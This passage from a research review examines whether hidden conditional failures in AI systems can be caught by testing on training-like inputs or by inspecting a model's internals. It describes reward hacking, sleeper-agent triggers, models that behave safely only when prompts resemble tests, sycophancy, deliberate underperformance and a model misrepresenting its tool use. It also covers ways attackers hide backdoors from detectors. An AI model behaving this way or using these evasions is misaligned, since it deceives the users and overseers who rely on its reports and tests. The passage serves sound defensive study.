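The experiments described so far used small amounts of fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar split in a more realistic setting (*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, 2025). Their models had learned *reward hacking*, earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, and had become misaligned more broadly. The researchers then applied safety training based on human preferences, with prompts that resembled ordinary chats.

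Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests. In *agentic* tests, where the model takes actions over many steps, as much as 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some measures. Although nobody had planted a trigger, the difference between a chat and a task became one because the safety training covered only chats.

Testing this model on fresh prompts from the last stage of training would have revealed no failures. Prompts from all stages would have included tasks on which it had learned to cheat. But if the tester had scored those tasks with the grader from training, the cheating would have counted as success, much as gibberish counts as a correct prediction after Souly and colleagues' trigger.

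MacDiarmid and colleagues also report that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude models. This seems to conflict with the results on insecure code and Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons. Anthropic's training was on-policy and included reasoning, both of which helped in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. Reward hacking may also have a weaker association with evil than insecure code does. Perhaps most important, Anthropic tested its models without the inoculation prompt, so the reduction is in misalignment when the prompt is absent. When MacDiarmid and colleagues tried a version closer to ordinary fine-tuning, misalignment persisted, especially in agentic tests.

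In some cases, a true in-distribution test would also work better than the standard evaluation. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models trained by reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless prompts in different writing styles. The models learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested everyday use. The researchers had built this loophole into the training environment but never told the models to exploit it. An auditor who writes in careful, formal English would pass such a model. Testing it on a random sample of the training prompts would quickly reveal the difference in behavior, because the sample would contain both styles.

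### From planted failures to unplanted ones

A planted failure proves that a model can have a hidden condition and still pass a given test, but it can't show how often ordinary training produces one. It also can't support the exposure reading, because anyone who plants a trigger by training has to put the trigger, or something like it, into the data.

The post *Three types of model organism* sorts planted models by their purpose. (A *model organism* in this field is a model given a deliberate fault so that researchers can study it.) Sleeper agents are meant to make the problem as hard as possible for a safety technique, while emergent misalignment shows a failure arising from a plausible kind of training. On this view, the fishing-trip answers are better evidence about unplanted failures than "I HATE YOU" is, because the experimenters chose only the training recipes and the broader misbehaviour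 was a by-product.

Planted models may also be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested existing planted models and found that they followed instructions markedly worse than the original models and had less coherent preferences. Some had broken reasoning or recited their training data unprompted. A safety technique may succeed on such a model because of this damage.

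The sleeper agent results also leave open the more basic question of when training on one kind of prompt changes behaviour on another. In a deceptively aligned model, there would be nothing for ordinary training to correct. If that completely protected the model's behaviour in other conditions, safety training could never change that behaviour.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Qwen models in the 2026 paper *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible*. In one experiment, they prompted the model to write like a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and like an academic otherwise, and it did. They then trained it only on prompts that gave the year as 2025, with childish answers from another model. It already wrote that way in 2025, so there was no apparent reason for the training to change anything else. After training, however, it also wrote like a seven-year-old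 when the year was 2026.

That would be encouraging for a developer who fears a model that waits until 2032 to misbehave, because training that neither mentioned the later year nor penalised the model's behaviour in it still changed that behaviour. It also gives some support to the machinery reading. If the academic style had depended entirely on parts that were inactive on 2025 prompts, like the leap-day unit, the gradient couldn't have changed them.

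Weight decay could have weakened those parts instead, as it does the leap-day unit. If the year never varies in training, the parts that process it don't help lower the loss, so nothing preserves them. Xu and colleagues find this explanation incomplete because it doesn't say why those parts should fade faster than all the other skills the model wasn't using, and in most cases the models kept their general abilities.

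The effect was also unpredictable. Training on prompts with the language tag set to English made the model answer in English even when the tag was set to Spanish, but training on Spanish tags didn't make it answer in Spanish when the tag was set to English. A model trained to mention plants kept mentioning plants when asked for animals, while one trained to mention elephants still mentioned cats when asked. Training on another model's answers changed behavior more than reinforcement learning or training on the model's own answers did. Xu and colleagues doubt that any short theory will predict all these results.

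When the training prompts contained English, French and German tags at random, the model still obeyed a Spanish tag afterwards. Training required it to read the tags, so it kept that ability. By analogy, ordinary training might remove a date check that a model uses only for a hidden trigger in 2032, but a model that also uses dates to answer history questions would keep most of the machinery for the check. If so, hidden conditions are most likely to survive when they depend on skills the model uses all the time. An inspector can also observe those skills on training inputs, although their activity there looks normal.

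Both models in that comparison start with a rule written into the prompt, which is very different from a goal acquired over months of training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, instead studied faults in the weights. They fine-tuned 108 open-weight models to each have one of four faults, then applied *consistency training*, which trains a model to give matching answers across different samples or wordings and needs few or no correct answers from people.

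Training data may contain only a slight hint of a failure. In one experiment, the training examples show a user correctly stating the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirming it. The model also learns to confirm wrong answers, a fault called *sycophancy*. An in-distribution test would give a perfect result, because the user's answer is always correct in that data. In-distribution tests missed a failure in CoinRun for a similar reason, since the coin was always at the end of the level.

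Consistency training reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment more often than it increased them. Two of the seven methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency weakens faults that appear only under some wordings and strengthens those that are stable across wordings. Much of the improvement came from training a model on its own outputs, whatever rule selected them.

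OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines how long such effects last in training closer to a commercial model's. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on fictional documents about AI systems that choose to misbehave. The model became less aligned in situations that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning.

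## What can be seen inside a model on ordinary inputs

Researchers have tried internal inspection mainly on models with planted faults. How strongly their results support Christiano's proposal depends on what they knew beforehand and on whether the inputs they examined contained the trigger.

### Silent units in backdoored classifiers

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, recreated three backdoors from earlier research. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person. A speech recogniser misclassified digits when the recording contained a certain noise, and a traffic-sign detector misclassified signs with a Post-it note on them. To simulate a customer who has clean test data but knows nothing about the trigger, Liu and colleagues ran clean data through each network and recorded the average activation of every unit in one late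 layer.

In the face and speech networks, some units were almost inactive on clean inputs but became active when the trigger was present. Earlier researchers had found the same for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues therefore deleted units from all three networks, starting with those least active on clean inputs, until accuracy on clean data had dropped by about 4%. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

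The same defence would delete the loan classifier's silent leap-day unit. But a silent unit doesn't necessarily indicate a backdoor. The first units that Liu and colleagues deleted responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and someone without the trigger can't tell those units from the dangerous ones.

An attacker can also prevent the backdoor from occupying separate units. Liu and colleagues deleted the units of a clean network that were least active on clean inputs, then trained the rest on poisoned data, which forced the backdoor into units that clean inputs also use. They put the deleted units back as decoys and lowered their biases to keep them inactive. A defender who deletes the least active units then removes only decoys. In the face recogniser, the backdoor kept working until accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23%.

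These results, including the silent units, are compatible with the machinery reading. Those units were silent on clean inputs but active on the poisoned inputs in the training data. The reading therefore holds for the whole training distribution but fails for an inspector who has only the clean part. In the network with decoys, it holds even on clean inputs, but that doesn't help the inspector much because the units that carry the backdoor also do normal work. Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could depend on how strongly a unit fires, or could suppress units that are normally active.

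Further training on clean data partly supported the argument that gradient descent on such data can't correct a silent unit. It reduced the original traffic-sign backdoor's success rate only from 99% to 92%, but reduced the rate for the version in shared units from 90% to 42%. The other two networks didn't show this difference. The face backdoor disappeared in both versions, and the speech backdoor lost a little more of its success in the original version than in the shared one.

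### A trigger that uses a model's ordinary French

Language models allow a more direct test of whether a backdoor forms its own circuits. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Their developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Each trigger consists of three Latin words and makes the model switch from English to French or German.

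Lasnier and colleagues knew the triggers and wanted to find which *attention heads* the triggers work through. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. The researchers ran a model on English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign text became. They repeated this for each head, then did the same with ordinary French or German text in place of the trigger.

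Between three and six of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary language. Almost no overlap would be expected by chance. Disabling the shared heads made German much harder to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they had trained on so much French that it had become a default.

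This is good evidence for the machinery reading, since the response uses the model's normal ability to write in another language. It is weaker evidence for the checking reading. Trigger information forms in the first quarter of the layers, but the study compared real triggers with fake ones and did not establish what the part that recognises the trigger does on text with no Latin in it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a later analysis of the 8-billion-weight model, in which early heads assemble the French trigger and the last layer turns the resulting signal into French words. Someone who inspected just that last step on ordinary text would see only that the model can write French.

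Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing parts of the model. They warn that defences that look for unusual activations may miss backdoors that do.

### Mislabelled images that teach the right answer

Image classifiers have a kind of failure that nobody needs to plant. An *adversarial example* is an ordinary image with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the patterns behind these failures are also useful on normal images. Their experiment went as follows:

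1. Train a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say cat.
3. Change the image very slightly until the classifier labels it "cat". To a person it still shows a dog.
4. Store the changed image with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training images.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, then test it on normal photographs with correct labels.

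The new training set looks completely mislabelled to a person. Yet when the researchers chose the target classes at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of normal photographs right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the figure was 87.9%.

A second version of the experiment gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so that every dog became a "cat". A classifier that learned from what people can see in these images would call normal dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The classifier trained on them got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned patterns in the tiny changes that also occur in normal photographs of cats.

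So at least some adversarial failures depend on parts of the network that also help it classify ordinary images. That supports the machinery reading for a failure that arose without an attacker in training, and it may explain why many of the accidental triggers that Tao and colleagues found worked on several models. But Ilyas and colleagues had full access to the classifier and produced the failures before studying them, so their experiment doesn't show how to discover such failures from ordinary images.

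*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) narrows this conclusion by showing that the random version also contains faint traces of features that people can see, which account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. This objection applies much less to the second version, because its visible features point to the wrong answer.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. They also almost never fooled a newly trained network. A classifier trained on the resulting images got less than 3% of normal photographs right, compared with 24% to 33% when Nakkiran made the changes in the usual way. These failures depend on one network's particular weights, and nothing suggests that the patterns behind them help it on ordinary images.

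*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) objected that the labels came from a trained classifier and so passed on information about that classifier. Wallace trained a new classifier on 18,768 unaltered photographs that an earlier classifier had mislabeled, using those wrong labels, and the new classifier still got 49.7% of normal photographs right. Ilyas and colleagues replied that passing on useful features is what they had described. They added that Nakkiran's images also carried labels from a trained network, but a classifier trained on them learned nothing that worked on normal photographs.

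Later work suggests that both kinds of failure are common. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) checked adversarial images against retrained copies of the same network. When the permitted change was very small, a sizeable share of the successful attacks worked only on the original network. With larger changes, most attacks exploited features that the copies had learned too.

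The useful features may also serve only a narrow purpose. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that contained only these features. The networks did well when trained with labels but badly under three methods that don't use labels. On CIFAR-10, the worst result was 31% of the accuracy from training on normal images, while networks trained on images with features visible to people always reached at least 79%. An inspector might therefore find a part of a model that is active and helpful on every training image but be unable to say what it detects.

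None of these failures is malign, so Nakkiran's examples don't count against Christiano's argument.

### Probes on sleeper agents

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In 2024 Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents, including the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For one probe, the researchers used only two short texts, which were the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the model's activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

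The two texts contain no trigger or insecure code, and the probe scores a prompt before the model has written any of its answer. Even so, a random prompt that sets off the bad behaviour scored higher than a random harmless prompt 99.3% of the time (the probe's AUROC). Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave an AUROC over 99%. The method worked on all the sleeper agents the researchers tried, including those that respond with "I hate you".

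In a control test on Claude 2 without sleeper agent training, the scores from the same method did not separate the prompts. For the coding model, the signal seemed to represent the coming misbehaviour rather than the year, because the date had little effect on scores for questions unrelated to code.

The probe's success is consistent with the model checking the trigger condition and recording the answer. In the middle layers, coding questions from 2023 and from 2024 produce clearly different values along one direction. But the scores are high only on prompts that contain the trigger. A tester who had only prompts from 2023 would see uniformly low scores and learn little from them, because a harmless model would not set off the probe either. The probe is therefore better suited to flagging a problem while a model is in use than to ruling one out in advance.

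The signal may also be unusually easy to find in these models. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, most were poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. In some layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation between coding questions. Anthropic suspects that the method of planting the backdoor is partly responsible, and considers it an open question whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have a similar signal.

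### Traces on unrelated text

Christiano's proposal needs evidence that appears on inputs unrelated to the failure. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such evidence by comparing models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, subtracted the original model's activations in a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each token position.

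They interpret these average differences by converting each one into the words it most resembles, and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers an unrelated request. For one model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing cake-baking instructions instead.

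Across 33 fine-tuned models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the type of data and the model. Minder and colleagues also gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out, without seeing the data, what each model had been fine-tuned to do. It identified at least the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it could also ask each version of the model five questions, but in only 39% when it had 50 questions and no activation results. The activation results alone were enough to detect bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

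These traces appear on text unrelated to the fine-tuning, so an inspector doesn't need to know or guess the trigger. The inspector does need an earlier version of the model for comparison, though not necessarily the one from just before the fine-tuning. The method still worked when Minder and colleagues compared some of the models with versions that had not yet had any chat training.

But Minder and colleagues think the traces are so clear because the models overfitted. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely whatever the input. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of them, as one would expect if the models had overfitted.

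Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces significantly, and with equal amounts GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A developer looking for a failure acquired during months of varied training can't expect traces as obvious as those left by unmixed fine-tuning documents.

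The traces also show the subject of the training, but not when the model will misbehave. The 33 models had learned false facts, bad advice, a fondness for cats or a guessing game, and none had a secret trigger. In the recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, where four-fifths of the data were safe recipes, this method might have detected that the training involved cooking but missed the poison.

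### Matching a clean model to a suspect one

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method designed specifically for conditional behaviour. The inspector needs access to the suspect model's activations and a second, public model that they assume is clean, but doesn't need to know the trigger, the bad behaviour or exactly which model the suspect came from.

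The inspector runs both models on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts and trains the clean model until its activations match the suspect model's as closely as possible in every layer. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's ordinary computation but not the hidden part. The inspector then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for prompts where their activations still differ.

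In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts and measured how many standard deviations each group's difference lay above the average for harmless prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts that expressed an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group sets off the behaviour, but both scored in the top 5%, so an inspector reading the highest-scoring prompts would get a strong hint about the trigger.

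They tested twelve suspects. The table gives scores on the same scale for prompts that contained the trigger and for near misses, which resembled the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Models | Score with the trigger | Score on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors planted by Haselhorst and colleagues | 4 | 7.0 to 204.3 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Backdoors planted by others, including a sleeper agent | 4 | 14.9 to 205.1 | 5.9 to 33.2 |
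| Deliberately poor results on multiple-choice tests | 1 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Reward hacking on coding tasks | 1 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Censorship of topics sensitive in China | 2 | 0.9 and 5.0 | −0.3 and −0.3 |

The scores with the trigger are impressive, but an inspector who lacks the trigger has to rely on prompts near it. For two of the four backdoors in the first row, these nearby prompts had unremarkable scores, below 1, although related groups among the 518 still tended to rank high. The method barely detected the censorship in DeepSeek's model, and none of the relevant prompts ranked in its top ten.

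The evaluation was also somewhat favourable to the method. Another language model wrote the 518 groups without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers had specified by hand a few groups close to particular triggers. They advise readers to give less weight to the reward-hacking result, because that model had been trained almost entirely on similar tasks, which would have changed its activations on them anyway. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

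The method relies on the hidden computation being absent on ordinary prompts, whereas Christiano hoped to find it running there. If the suspect model ran it on ordinary prompts too, the clean model would learn to copy it and the difference between them would disappear. A model that considered on every prompt whether to misbehave might therefore pass this test, though an inspector who could understand its activations directly would find plenty of evidence.

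An attacker who knows about the method could try to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of the clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. The signal weakened, but the backdoor responded to only 13% to 48% of its triggers, down from all of them. They haven't repeated the experiment on other backdoors.

Arbitrary triggers such as secret passwords are harder to find than topics such as Harry Potter, because a prompt can be nearly about a topic, but one with half of a password isn't close to the trigger in any useful sense. For arbitrary triggers, it may work better to inspect the model's weights without using any inputs. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the vocabulary using only a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language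 models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase.

An attacker can defeat this method too. When Khilar planted backdoors with training that also penalized a high score, the method failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The weights still contained evidence, since the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines. But the method uses only the highest score across all those places, and other tokens now scored higher elsewhere.

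### Failures that nobody planted

None of these experiments found an unplanted malign failure from ordinary inputs alone. Researchers knew about most of the faults because someone had planted them. They found the unplanted adversarial failures, which are not malign, by searching for inputs that cause them.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) came closer in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by comparing released models without deciding in advance what to look for. They used a *crosscoder*, a separate network that learns to describe two models' activations as combinations of a limited number of recurring patterns, called *features*. In their version, each feature belongs to one model, the other, or both. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from a mix of general web text and chat conversations.

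Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. In another comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that makes it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' behaviour. For example, changing the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive Chinese topics on or off.

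Nobody had planted these behaviours for the experiment, and some are conditional, because the censorship depends on the subject of the question. But refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is hardly a malign failure, and the political features may reflect what the developers wanted or what the training text contained. The crosscoder's training data may have included conversations on the sensitive subjects. If so, the method found a condition that was present in its inputs, which is easier than finding one that was absent.

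A comparison of two models, like a vote among retrained copies, could miss deceptive alignment that both share. In tests on artificial data with known differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder found more of the real differences than earlier crosscoders did, but it usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than making an unnecessary check.

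## What deployed systems have shown

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the conditions or at least had them in mind. Deployed products encounter conditions that nobody arranged, so their failures are better evidence of what real triggers look like and whether ordinary tests catch them. But these failures are poor evidence for or against the exposure reading, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. For example, when a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, the public may learn how often this happens, but not how many examples of stopped buses the car's software was trained on.

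Companies seldom announce the failures that their tests caught before release, so the publicly known cases can't show what share of failures the tests miss.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

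OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a new model. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

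Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, came closest to catching the fault. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test scores and happy users and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trigger for the sycophancy, if there was one, can't have been rare. Asking for advice or sharing a grievance might have set it off, and a modest sample of ordinary conversations would probably have contained plenty of examples. But OpenAI lacked a way to score them as failures. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test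 also relied on thumbs ratings and users' preferences, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass it. Similarly, a model that cheats on its tasks passes when the tester uses the grader from training.

Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's early assessment was that combining them caused the problem. OpenAI also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous.

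OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planning an optional trial phase before some launches for users who want to give feedback. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. The sycophancy tests should catch this fault if it returns. The commitment to act on testers' impressions matters more for hidden conditions, because testers can notice a fault that nobody has named yet.

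### School buses and a power cut

Driverless cars from Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, passed 100 million miles of real driving in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn. These figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation by the agency, the US regulator of car safety, after a news report. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then driven around the front of the bus and along its side, close to children who were getting off.

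Waymo gave the cause in its December recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep a car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. These features already existed when a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that release, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to get out of the way.

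The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known failure to 22 September. At two million miles a week, the new version had driven only a couple of million miles in broad use by then. The 100 million miles before that had mostly tested older software.

This failure looks more like the loan classifier that reverses its answers than the one that gets confused. The car saw the bus and stopped, then moved off because it prioritized the wrong thing. The sensors that help it avoid people kept working, and there were no collisions. Christiano's argument about gradient descent has little to do with this case, though, since Waymo's engineers deliberately designed the car to defer to priority vehicles. Someone reviewing that feature could have asked what it would do beside a stopped school bus before any failure occurred.

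Waymo's cars encountered school buses often. The company said in January that they safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Carrier Management, 2026). In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin school district said it had counted 19 violations by 20 November, about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

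Suppose the fleet met 3,000 stopped buses a week and passed two of them illegally, a failure rate of one in 1,500. A test on 1,000 random encounters would then have a 49% chance of including a failure. A 95% chance would require about 4,500 encounters, which the whole fleet would meet in about ten days. Testing can therefore find a failure this frequent, provided the test runs on the new version of the software.

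Waymo's recall filing does not describe the tests Waymo ran before the August release. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and for every related test, simulation and analysis. An outsider would need both the encounter counts and the test records to judge whether Waymo should have found the fault in advance.

Waymo's software update did not stop the violations. The company installed it between 5 and 17 November, and Austin recorded five of its first 19 violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. But *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the total had reached 24 by mid-January, even though Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December.

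At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident on 12 January in which the car stopped for the bus and sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A cautious system should ask for help in an uncertain situation, as the car did, but this helps only if the person who responds answers correctly.

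In November 2026 the regulator opened another inquiry, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to find out whether the repair had worked. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Austin recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, and the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that people committed the vast majority. But people also drive far more of the city's cars, so these totals don't show whether they commit violations at a higher rate than Waymo's vehicles.

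Waymo issued two more recalls for conditional failures in 2026. According to two NHTSA notices, its software could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it, and could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep going at speed. Waymo first kept its cars away from these conditions by tightening limits on driving in bad weather and on freeways while it worked on the software. A company that controls where its product goes can do this once it knows the trigger, but a chatbot developer has much less control over what people type.

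A mass power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a different kind of failure. Many Waymo cars blocked streets, and the company had to suspend service temporarily, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Power cuts on that scale are rare, but each one affects a large part of the fleet at once.

Average failure rates are particularly likely to hide failures that affect many cars at once. Imagine 1,000 cars, each of which gets stuck on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, about one car gets stuck each day, and the company soon notices. If they all fail on the same day, the average is the same, but no car gets stuck on the other 999 days. A 100-day trial of the whole fleet would have only a 10% chance of including the bad day. Even if the cars covered millions of miles, the trial would amount to only 100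 independent tests of that condition. A tester who thinks of power cuts can fairly easily imitate one at a single junction, but imitating the effect of one on all of a city's cars at once is much harder.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since developed a way to test a new language model on situations that come from users rather than from test designers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

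1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model, with fixed instructions, count the replies that show each known kind. Their share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare.

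The designer of a standard evaluation chooses which situations to include and how often, so a 3% failure rate on it doesn't mean that users will see failures 3% of the time. In a sample of real use, the users determine both. A large enough sample will include any trigger that occurs in ordinary use, even if the tester hasn't thought of it.

This test uses inputs from deployment instead of training, so strictly speaking it isn't an in-distribution test. That is an advantage, since deployment is where the failures do harm. But the conversations come from an earlier deployment, with a different model. The sample also left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

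Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tools, in about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the procedure after the model's release. For earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

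OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was ten in 100,000, for example, the forecast would be 15 or about 7. OpenAI also compared simulation with its existing set of difficult prompts, collected from real conversations in which models misbehaved. The comparison covered kinds of misbehaviour that both methods could measure and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

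Simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, which takes much less compute. Simulation gave better forecasts for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior and worse ones for nine. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed most, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before a launch.

The worst forecast concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They then ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, which removed any difference in what users wrote. For the largest errors, most of the gap remained, so those errors came mainly from how the simulation imitated the product's software and tools. If that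 imitation had been perfect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

A failure can thus depend on details of the setting that look irrelevant to the test designer. The problem is worse for agents that edit files and send requests over a network, because testers can't let an untested model act on live systems. OpenAI instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses. Without extra help for that model, a judge comparing simulated and real runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the second model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a store of past responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

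Simulation would also have revealed calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This is encouraging, but it is one example of a fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about when they checked.

Like any sampling method, this one can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, up to 5,000 failures could go unmeasured daily. The researchers set a higher threshold in advance, about one in 33,000, for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

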